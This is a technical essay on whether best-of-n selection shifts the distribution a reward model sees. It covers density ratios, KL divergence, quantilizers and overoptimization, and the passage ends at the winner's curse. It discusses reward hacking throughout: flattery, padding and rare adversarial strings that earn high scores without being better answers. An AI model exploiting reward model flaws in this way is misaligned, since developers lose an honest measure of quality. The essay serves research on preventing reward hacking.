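# Whether best-of-n outputs count as in-distribution for a reward model

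## How best-of-n selection uses a reward model

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring response. A reward model is a neural network, usually a modified language model, that developers train to estimate how good a response is. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used. They also report a concern from recent theoretical work that selection by a learned score is open to reward hacking, in which a response gets a high score because of a weakness in the reward model without being a better response.

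How far to trust the scores depends partly on the reward model's training data. Learned models tend to make small errors on inputs that resemble their training data, and larger, less predictable errors on inputs that do not. A change from the first kind of input to the second is a distribution shift. Best-of-n is hard to classify because it returns only responses that the unchanged language model could have written unaided, but returns some of them far more often than the language model would.

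### Training a reward model on pairs

For most tasks, nobody can write down a formula for a good response. The true reward is the quality that developers want the reward model to measure, such as correctness or human preference, and they usually estimate it from comparisons. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on 21 language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", but the person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. A training set for a reward model holds thousands of such records, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected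 one.

Some developers use another language model or an automatic check of the answer, rather than a person, to label the responses. Others collect rankings and split them into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs.

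To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then adjust the whole network until the scores fit the recorded choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

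Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log(p) over all pairs, where p is the probability the formula gives to the judge's choice. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning by itself. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, which only needs to rank responses to the same prompt.

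Developers test the trained reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, generated 100,000 comparisons and reserved a tenth of them for this purpose. The held-out error is the reward model's average error on such unseen examples from its own training distribution. Developers can measure it as the share of pairs that the scores put in the wrong order, or as the average of −log(p) again. Even a perfect reward model would misorder some pairs, because judges are inconsistent. Under the formula, they choose the worse response about 27% of the time when the true gap is 1. Because the held-out error is an average, it weights each kind of response by how often it appears in the dataset, so a kind that appears in one pair out of ten thousand barely affects it.

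The public benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users, with responses from 20 language models or from human writers. In five of its six parts, a reward model must give its top score to the one correct response among four, so guessing earns 25%. This is close to how best-of-n uses a reward model, but the responses come from the benchmark's own pool of models, so a reward model's accuracy on them is not strictly its held-out error.

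### The procedure and its uses

The base policy is the language model together with its sampling settings. These include the temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less likely, and any rule that cuts off unlikely words altogether. For a given prompt, best-of-n then runs as follows:

1. Draw n responses independently from the base policy. These are the candidates.
2. Score every candidate with the reward model.
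3. Return the candidate with the highest score. This is the winner.

If the reward model scores four candidates 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees only the first, which has the highest score. With n = 1, the procedure is the same as sampling from the base policy. Gao and colleagues treat "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-n, though some writers reserve "rejection sampling" for a training method that builds on it.

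Best-of-n uses more computation at inference time to produce better answers. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 independent samples. Customers could not use that feature when the model came out. The trade publication R&D World reported that, for a coding test of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic sampled parallel attempts, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Lambert writes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. The method also suits companies that rent a model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third party's in-car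 assistant using feedback from its own drivers. The manufacturer cannot change the model's parameters, but it can draw several responses and pick one.

The other main use is choosing training data. Developers generate several responses to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the language model on them. Lambert reserves the name "rejection sampling" for this method and lists Llama 2 Chat and WebGPT among the systems whose developers used it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) calls it a common component of modern post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

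Some of these pipelines depart from the three steps above. *RubricHub* (2026) uses several models to generate candidates for each question and scores them against a list of weighted criteria instead of using a reward model trained on pairs. Other developers pool the responses to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the five best overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another, whereas strict best-of-n would keep one per prompt.

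Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both risk overoptimization, in which true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising under stronger selection or training. Gao and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In best-of-n, a larger n means stronger selection. Experimenters have observed the fall there and in reinforcement learning, which uses the score to change the language model itself. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. Typical symptoms are long, confident, unhelpful answers or strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

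### Support and density

Two properties of a distribution matter for what follows. Its support is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. Its density is how much probability it puts on each outcome or region of outcomes. Take two dice, both numbered one to six, one fair and the other loaded towards the high numbers:

| Face | Fair die | Loaded die | Loaded ÷ fair |
|---|---|---|---|
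| 1 | 6/36 | 1/36 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6/36 | 3/36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6/36 | 5/36 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 6/36 | 7/36 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 6/36 | 9/36 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 6/36 | 11/36 | 1.83 |

The two dice have the same support because they can show the same faces, but their densities differ on every face. The last column gives the density ratio, which is one density divided by the other. It shows how much more or less often each face comes up on the loaded die. A die with a seven on it would also differ in support.

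For a language model, the outcomes are whole responses. The model gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so any string of words up to the maximum length can occur, including gibberish, unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely words. The support is therefore enormous, and we learn very little about a response from knowing that it is in the support. A language model's behavior depends almost entirely on the density, which is how probable each response is.

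### Training responses, candidates and winners

Liu and colleagues warn that good predictions on the distribution that produced a reward model's training data do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that results from optimising for high scores. Best-of-n involves a third distribution, because the responses that the reward model scores are distributed differently from the responses that best-of-n returns.

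The training responses, meaning those in the reward model's comparison data, sometimes come from the base policy itself. Gao and colleagues, for example, drew each pair of responses from that policy. Often the training responses come from elsewhere. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used a public reward model, trained on data from other sources, to choose among responses from language models deliberately given faults. So the training responses and the candidates may or may not share a distribution. Selection doesn't cause a gap between them, since any gap would exist even at n = 1.

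The candidates are independent draws from the base policy. If they are numbered before they are scored, each numbered candidate has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary response from the model.

The sample that the reward model scores highest does not follow the same distribution as a single sample, even though every sample comes from the same model. The same thing happens with two fair dice, one red and one blue. Someone who always records the red die records a six one time in six. Someone who records the higher die records a six whenever either die shows a six, which happens in 11 of the 36 combinations, and a one only when both dice show a one, which happens in 1 of 36. This is the same distribution as the loaded die in the table. Both dice are fair, but the recorded numbers are skewed because the person chooses which die to record after seeing the result.

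Best-of-n samples n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore treat the selected responses as draws from a second policy, which differs from the base policy whenever n exceeds 1 and becomes more concentrated on high scores as n grows. Responses selected in separate runs on the same prompt are still independent of one another, but they are draws from this second policy.

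Best-of-n selection can make a rare kind of response common. Suppose that one in a hundred responses from the base policy ends with a line of flattery, and that the reward model scores those responses above all others. With n = 100, about 63% of runs include at least one flattering candidate, and selection picks a flattering response in every one of those runs. Flattery therefore appears in about 1% of the responses the reward model scores but about 63% of the responses users read. If the reward model's training responses came from the same base policy, about 1% of those were flattering too.

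People disagree about whether best-of-n selection causes a distribution shift for the reward model, and the answer affects where to look for the cause when the selected outputs are bad. One comment on leogao's forum post *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. A reward model is less valid outside its training distribution, and it also captures its training data imperfectly.

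Best-of-n outputs could count as in-distribution for the reward model that selected them, because it scores only candidates, which are ordinary draws from the base policy. Another view is that they are out-of-distribution, because users receive only the selected responses, which are concentrated among high-scoring responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. A third view is that selection alone explains the failures of best-of-n, because taking the highest of n imperfect scores favours responses that the reward model has overrated, even where its errors are no larger than usual.

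## The case that best-of-n outputs are in-distribution

Every response that best-of-n returns is sampled from the base policy. Unless otherwise stated, this section assumes that the reward model was trained on responses from the same policy, so the responses it scores come from the same source as its training data.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model that writes the responses, whereas best-of-n samples from the same model however large n is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization in reinforcement learning as a distribution shift. Developers train the reward model on responses from one version of the language model, then use it to score responses from later versions that drift increasingly far from the first. The researchers periodically retrained the reward model, giving more weight to old examples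 that the current version was likelier to write, and got better results on summarisation and chat tasks.

Some experimental designs seem to assume that best-of-n outputs are in-distribution. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested whether reward models still work under distribution shift by running best-of-n on a second language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, as well as on GLM4-9B-chat. The shift in that test is the change of language model, so best-of-n on GLM4-9B-chat is in effect the unshifted case.

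These arguments apply to the candidates, but the winners have a different distribution. The better argument for the in-distribution view is that there is a strict limit on how much the two distributions can differ.

### Why the density ratio never exceeds n

Suppose that the base policy writes a certain response with probability p. The response can win only if it is among the n candidates. Each candidate has probability p of being that response, and the chance that at least one of them is cannot be more than the sum of the n separate chances. So:

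probability as the winner ≤ n × p

Dividing both sides by p shows that the density ratio is at most n. The proof does not use the reward model, so the same bound holds for an excellent reward model, a random one, or one an attacker designed to pick the worst available response.

The argument also applies to a set of responses, which is more useful because any particular long answer will hardly ever come up twice. If p is the total base probability of the set, best-of-n returns a member of it with probability at most np. If one response in a million contains dangerous medical advice, then with n = 100 at most one winner in 10,000 does, even if the reward model gives such advice its highest scores. The limit is less useful for common faults. The flattery appeared in 1% of base responses, so at n = 100 the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing (the true figure was 63%).

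Most responses stay well below the limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the exact probabilities for a language model with finitely many possible responses. Suppose the responses lie end to end on a line from 0 to 1, lowest score first, each taking up a length equal to its base probability. Drawing a candidate is then like picking a random point on the line, and the winner is the response under the rightmost of n points. All n points land to the left of a position a with probability aⁿ, so a response that occupies the line from a to b wins with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. In the two-dice example, the six occupies the line from 5/6 to 1, so it wins with probability 1 − 25/36 = 11/36, as in the table.

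When each response takes up only a tiny length, the result simplifies to a formula that *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives for scores without ties:

density ratio = n × (score percentile)ⁿ⁻¹

Here the percentile is a fraction between 0 and 1. For n = 16 it gives:

| Score percentile | Density ratio |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0.0005 |
| 83rd | about 1 |
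| 90th | 3.3 |
| 99th | 13.8 |
| 100th | 16 |

Selection makes a response more common only if it scores above roughly the 83rd percentile, and only the very highest-scoring responses become almost 16 times as common.

Developers can estimate the ratio for a given response without running best-of-n, because it depends only on the response's percentile. *BOND* (2024), which presents a way to train a language model to imitate best-of-n, does this by drawing extra responses from the base policy and counting how many score no higher. Schweisthal and colleagues also estimate the ratio from base policy samples, though an estimate from a finite sample is generally biased. They use it to reweight old comparisons between pairs of ordinary responses to estimate how often a best-of-n response would beat an ordinary one. The reweighting is possible because the old data already contain the kinds of response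 that best-of-n favours, though up to n times less often than best-of-n produces them. This is probably the most practical sense in which best-of-n outputs are in-distribution.

### The limit on average error

A limit on probabilities is also a limit on averages. Give every response an error that is never negative, such as the absolute difference between its score and its true reward. To get the average error of the winners, multiply each response's error by its probability of winning and add up the results. Every one of those probabilities is at most n times the base probability, so:

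average error of the winners ≤ n × average error under the base policy

If a reward model's average error over ordinary responses is 0.05, then its average error over best-of-16 winners is at most 0.8. The average would reach 0.8 only if all of the error were in the few responses with the highest scores. If the error were spread evenly, the average would stay at 0.05.

The limit requires nonnegative errors because positive and negative errors can cancel. If a reward model overrates half of all responses by 1 and underrates the other half by 1, its average signed error is zero. The limit, n times that average, would also be zero, yet best-of-n will tend to return responses from the overrated half. With absolute errors, the average is 1 and the limit holds. The limit is also a multiple of the error on base policy responses, which the held-out error reflects only if the training responses came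 from that policy. Turning a limit on error into a guarantee about true reward requires further theorems.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same reasoning in a design for safer software agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. If its objective leaves out the harm of a market crash, an agent that looks for the best possible action may cause one. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated objective, then picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%.

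A quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions makes those actions ten times as likely as before and all others impossible. The density ratio is therefore at most 10, so expected harm can grow by at most a factor of 10, even if the designers forgot to specify that harm. With the top 1%, the maximum factor is 100. Best-of-n with n = 10 has the same worst case as the top-10% quantilizer.

Quantilizers score higher than best-of-n under the same ceiling on the density ratio. Ryan Carey explains in the forum post *when to use quantilization* (2019) that Taylor proved no other strategy with the same ceiling does better on the stated objective. With a ceiling of 10, a quantilizer's choices have an average score percentile of 95, against about 91 for best-of-10. Best-of-n is easier to run because it doesn't require working out where the top tenth begins.

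The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. Carey trusts it because people who write down an objective may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. Similarly, for reward models, a fault that is common in the base policy appears often in the training comparisons, so the judges have had many chances to mark it down. Because of the same cancelling problem, the guarantee also requires that the forgotten effects are all harms. If they could be gains or losses of any size, Carey writes, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution would still have a guarantee.

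Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and best-of-n can share this weakness. An agent that makes ten decisions in a row, each by best-of-4, can make a particular sequence of decisions up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely, so a small n at each step is not much of a safeguard for the task as a whole.

### Thirty nats of optimisation

Gao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n against the same kind of reward model, and wrote that best-of-n "searches very locally around the initial policy". They measured distance from that policy by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio. For best-of-n, it grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so even n = 60,000 gives only about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number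 of steps. They still expected most of the eventual fall in true reward, with either method, to come from responses outside the reward model's training distribution, and did not conclude that best-of-n outputs are in-distribution.

In December 2022, several researchers argued about whether staying close to the original model makes best-of-n safer, in the comments on Buck's (2022) forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The commenter davidad (David Dalrymple) pointed out that in ordinary text, qualities that impress human judges, such as seeming well reasoned, tend to go with qualities that people want, such as being consistent. Filtering finished responses keeps this correlation, davidad argued, while reinforcement learning pushes the model to break it. Erik Jenner replied that strong enough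 filtering can break it too.

Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, then wrote that reinforcement learning finds responses 30 or more nats away from the base policy "all the time", whereas nobody will ever run best-of-n with n = exp(30), which is about ten trillion. Chan added that best-of-exp(30) would not be clearly safe either. The np limit is consistent with this, because at that n, a kind of response that the base policy writes once in ten trillion attempts could make up more than half of the winners.

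Jenner answered that reinforcement learning might still do worse than best-of-exp(30) with the same 30 nats, because it can reach a high score in a different way. If two quantities X and Y are positively correlated, drawing 1,000 pairs and keeping the one with the highest X will very likely give an unusually high Y too. Changing the process so that X is always that high may not, and if the change only shifts the average of X, Y does not rise at all. Chan accepted this, and the two agreed that they did not really disagree.

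The two methods also differ at 30 nats in how much more likely they can make a single response. Best-of-exp(30) cannot make any response more than exp(30) times as likely. In reinforcement learning, the 30 nats limit only an average over responses, so single responses have no such ceiling. Another of Chan's examples in the discussion under Buck's post shows why a ceiling is useful. In it, a million normal sentences have rewards between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences with a reward above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times, and best-of-100 would do much the same. Chan wrote that in reinforcement learning it is very hard to set the penalty for leaving the base policy so that the model improves without repeating the adversarial sentence over and over.

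### Why shared support proves little

The first argument of this section, that every winner could have come from the base policy unaided, usually applies to the outputs of a model after reinforcement learning too. Softmax, the function that language models use to turn raw numbers into word probabilities, never gives exactly zero. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that every allowed finite sequence therefore keeps a positive probability, however developers train the model. The original model could in principle write anything that the retrained one writes. If this were enough to make an output in-distribution, reinforcement learning would cause no distribution shift either.

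Wahi calls support "usually the wrong distinction" for this reason. A behaviour can lie within the support and still be too rare to find with any practical number of samples. Whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how probable the exploit is under the base policy and how many candidates are sampled.

Support alone would be enough only if the reward model's average absolute error under the base policy were exactly zero. Its error would then be zero on every response in the support, and selection could be arbitrarily strong. For a softmax model, the reward model would have to score every possible string correctly. With any error above zero, however small, support alone doesn't limit how bad the winners can be.

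Some sampling settings remove many responses from the support. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next words at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. Both give all other words a probability of exactly zero. (Rounding can do the same to extremely small probabilities, an exception that Chan also noted.) Best-of-n can never return a response that the settings have excluded, because p is zero and so np is zero for every n. This protects against exploits made of strange, improbable words, but not against flattery or padding, which consist of ordinary words.

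Under truncation, best-of-n and reinforcement learning can differ in support, because retraining changes the model's probabilities and the same rule may then allow words it used to exclude. But support is a crude test, because one slightly unusual word is enough to put an otherwise ordinary answer outside it. Truncation can also cause a shift at n = 1, where there is no selection. If developers train a reward model on top-p samples and later draw candidates without the cut-off, some candidates will fall outside the support of the training data.

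The strength of the in-distribution view therefore depends almost entirely on how large n is relative to how rare the fault is. With n = 4, a fault that appears in one base response in 1,000 appears in at most one winner in 250, so it is fair to say that little has changed. At n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, the same fault could appear in practically every winner, although each winner would still be a response that the base policy wrote unaided.

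## The case that best-of-n outputs are a shifted distribution

The case for calling best-of-n outputs a shifted distribution starts from how often each kind of response appears. Two distributions can differ greatly in this respect even if they have the same support and a bounded density ratio. If most of the selected responses are of a kind that almost never appears in the reward model's training data, the reward model has had little chance to learn how good they are.

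Yu, Wu and Block (2026) write in *From Curiosity to Caution* that a reward model may approximate the true reward well on typical responses, but that as n increases, best-of-n "selects more atypical responses lying outside the training distribution". Those responses score highly because of features that only correlated with quality in the training data. Gao and colleagues had earlier suggested how this could happen with length. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length in general, even past the point where it helps.

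Best-of-n outputs can be literally "outside" the reward model's training distribution when the reward model comes from another project, as in Yu and colleagues' tests, but selection does not cause that gap. If the training responses come from the base policy, as this section assumes, "outside" has to mean "very rare in". How rare depends on n, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about the reward model.

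### Where the winners fall

Ordinary responses are spread evenly across score percentiles from 0 to 1. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same scale and note that it loses little generality. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and converting them to percentiles keeps that order.

As before, the winner lies below a percentile u with probability uⁿ. The density is the rate at which that probability rises as u increases:

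density of the winner's percentile = n × uⁿ⁻¹

This matches the density ratio, because ordinary responses have a density of 1 everywhere on the scale.

With n = 64, the median winner is at the 98.9th percentile, and 47% of winners are above the 99th (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), compared with 1% of ordinary responses. With n = 1,000, almost all winners are above the 99th. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a defect confined to the top percentile can dominate what users receive while hardly changing any average over all responses. The usual measures of a reward model, such as accuracy on comparisons, are such averages.

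The top candidates in best-of-n are also much closer in rank than the responses in a typical training comparison. In best-of-64, the top two candidates are on average 1.5 percentile points apart, at about the 98.5th and 96.9th percentiles. Two responses drawn at random are on average 33 points apart. Training on random pairs therefore mostly teaches a reward model to separate responses that are far apart in rank, whereas the final choice in best-of-n is between top responses that are close in rank.

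### From the density to the KL divergence

The logarithm of the density ratio, which the KL divergence averages over the winners, splits into two parts:

log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) × log u

The first part is the same for every winner, so we only need the average of log u. For an ordinary response, −log u follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. This is the distribution of the waiting time for a random event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. The winner has the largest u of the n candidates and therefore the smallest −log u, which corresponds to the first of n atoms to decay. With n atoms, the average wait for the first decay is 1/n. The average of log u over the winners is therefore −1/n, and:

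KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, also derives the formula from exponential distributions and obtains several other distance measures from the same density.

### Ties and repeated responses

The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and each score belongs to only one response. Language models produce discrete responses, and some are common enough to appear several times among the candidates. Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact anyway, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that it is only an upper bound for discrete responses.

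A common response covers a whole interval of the percentile scale. The winner's density is higher at the top of the interval than at the bottom, but every point in the interval represents the same text, so only the average density affects how often the response wins. This averaging can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Tied responses also share an interval, so they have the same effect if best-of-n breaks ties at random.

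The correction can be large. Suppose selection uses a pass-or-fail check that half of all responses pass. Even if it returns a pass every time, passes become only twice as common, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

Another example in the same paper has five possible responses. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the KL divergence soon levels off at about 1.39 nats (log 4), because best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common responses. Around n = 10,000, it climbs again towards 9.21 nats as the rare response begins to appear among the candidates. So even if the winning responses have stopped changing as n increases, they may still change at a larger n.

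The formula's error is negligible for long answers. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats when δ is one in a billion and n = 1,000. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* treats the formula as nearly exact in general, because most prompts have a vast number of possible responses and each is very improbable. But the formula fails for prompts with predictable answers. With Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google, it was already well above the true value at about n = 20 for questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

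### Four measures of the shift

The KL divergence is one of several ways to measure how far the winners have moved from the base policy. These values assume continuous scores:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Mean squared density ratio | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 | 32 | 0.92 |
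| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.99 |

The density ratio is at most n, and only the very top of the ranking reaches that bound. The mean squared density ratio over the base policy is n²/(2n − 1), a little over n/2. This is a rough guide to how much information is lost by reweighting ordinary responses to stand in for winners. At n = 64, it takes about 32 reweighted ordinary responses to provide as much information as one real winner, and at n = 1,000 it takes about 500. Developers who reuse old data this way therefore need more of it as n grows.

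Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For ordinary responses and best-of-64 winners, the set with the largest difference is the top 6.4% of ordinary responses by score, which contains 98.5% of winners. The distance is therefore about 0.92, so the two distributions are almost separate. Given only the percentile of a response that was equally likely to come from either distribution, someone could correctly tell which one it came from 96% of the time.

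### How slow growth hides a large change

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concludes from the logarithmic growth of the KL divergence that best-of-n is only suitable for "a small amount of optimization". That is reasonable as a comparison with reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's work on summarisation and similar tasks, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall, which is much more than best-of-n reaches at ordinary values of n.

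A KL divergence of a few nats is a large change in which responses users see. OpenAI points out that if someone keeps sampling until a response falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is −log of the set's base probability. The 3.17 nats for n = 64 are therefore equivalent to discarding about 96% of the model's responses, and the 5.91 nats for n = 1,000 to keeping one response in 368. As Wahi remarks, the divergence grows slowly with n, but it does grow.

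### A flaw in one response per thousand

Suppose that 0.1% of base policy responses have a certain flaw, and that the reward model scores these responses above all others. Best-of-n then selects a flawed response whenever at least one of the n candidates is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This probability is 0.1% at n = 1, 1.6% at n = 16, 6.2% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. From n = 64 to n = 1,000, the KL divergence from the base policy less than doubles, but the flaw becomes about ten times as common.

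A developer who tests the system at a small n may therefore miss the problem. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two reward models' responses have the same average true reward at every percentile except in the top fraction δ, the average true reward of their best-of-n winners can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of rewards. The top 0.1% thus has little influence until n approaches 1,000, however bad the responses there are. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to assume that an improvement will continue beyond the largest n they have tested.

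The example is a worst case, because it puts the flawed responses at the top. If they were scattered evenly through the ranking, they would make up 0.1% of winners at every n. If they all sat near the 95th percentile, they would rise to about 0.7% of winners at n = 16, fall to 0.25% at n = 64, and practically disappear by n = 1,000, because higher-scoring candidates would beat them. Stronger selection therefore removes some flaws while making others more common.

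There is some evidence that bad responses collect among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports scores for 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out. At the extremes, a wider spread can outweigh a lower average. Suppose correct and incorrect responses are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. The two kinds are then equally common above a score of 2, but above 4 there are about 17 incorrect responses for every correct one.

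### How many training comparisons come from the top

Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons. If the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the base policy, the chance that both fall in the top 1/64 by score is 1 in 4,096, so about 22 of the 90,000 comparisons would meet that condition. For the top 1/1,000, the chance is one in a million and the expected number is 0.09, so most datasets of this size would contain none.

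| | Top 1/64 | Top 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with both responses there | 22 | 0.09 |
| Comparisons with exactly one there | about 2,770 | about 180 |

These counts assume that scores are continuous, that each prompt has its own percentiles, and that nobody chose the pairs for their quality. They also ignore any effect of training on how the training examples themselves rank.

The cut-off at the top 1/n is somewhat arbitrary. It includes about 63% of winners, while the top 5/n includes more than 99%. With the wider cut-off, about 550 comparisons have both responses near the top for n = 64, so it is debatable whether there is a shortage. For n = 1,000 there are still only about two, which is a severe shortage.

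Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. If developers sampled responses at random, they would need about 8 million comparisons to get 2,000 in which both responses are in the top 1/64, and two billion to get 2,000 in which both are in the top 1/1,000. The threshold of 2,000 is for training a reward model on the whole range of responses, so it's only a loose guide to how many comparisons a reward model needs at the top.

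A reward model may judge high-scoring responses correctly even if it was trained on few comparisons between them. It also learns about these responses from comparisons that pair one of them with an ordinary response, and it can apply what it has learned from other responses. If it has learned to spot an algebra mistake from mediocre solutions, it may well spot the same mistake in an otherwise excellent one.

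If 0.1% of responses have the flaw, about 180 of the 90,000 comparisons would include one of them, and judges who noticed the flaw would usually prefer the other response. That might be enough to teach the reward model to penalize it. But if the 0.1% is made up of a hundred different flaws, each appears in only about two comparisons, and the reward model could easily miss any of them. If it overrates even one, that flaw would appear in about 1% of winners at n = 1,000, compared with one in 100,000 ordinary responses.

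### Distance is not error

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of winners has moved from the base policy. Like the limit on the density ratio, it's the same for a good reward model and a useless one. Suppose a program assigns each possible response a fixed but arbitrary number, for example by hashing its text, and best-of-64 returns the response with the highest number. The KL divergence from the base policy is 3.17 nats, just as it would be with a perfect reward model. But these winners are on average no better or worse than ordinary responses, while those chosen by a perfect reward model would be much better.

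Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the average true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n increases. The KL divergence grows in the same way in all four cases. Predicting which will occur requires the average true reward of responses at each score percentile u. Gui and colleagues show that the true reward of best-of-n is the average of these values, weighted by n × uⁿ⁻¹. If true reward keeps rising with the percentile all the way to the top, increasing n never lowers the average, however far the distribution of selected responses shifts. A fall at large n requires true reward to drop somewhere in the ranking, and we can only find out whether it does by labelling responses from that part.

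Distance is also a weak guide when comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, and that a change unrelated to reward can add many nats harmlessly. In the *BoNBoN Alignment* experiments, response length varied a lot between trained models in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a more extreme result for reinforcement learning. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, then some policies can earn arbitrarily high scores with no gain in true reward over the base model, even under a KL penalty.

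The density formula and the count of comparisons show that, once n is large, the winners are a very different group from the training responses, and the reward model's training data contains little direct evidence about how they compare with one another. It is less certain that this is why best-of-n fails. Wahi points out that a reward model can already make large errors close to the base policy, so best-of-n can select for those errors even when the responses are all of a familiar kind.

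## The case that selection alone explains the failures

According to the third view, best-of-n fails because picking the highest score favors responses that the reward model overrates, an error it already makes on ordinary responses. Best-of-n would then go wrong even if the reward model were just as accurate on the kinds of response that win as on any other kind.

### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated, so the winner pays too much, an effect called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for a decision maker who compares options using imperfect estimates. Even if none of the estimates is biased, the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate.

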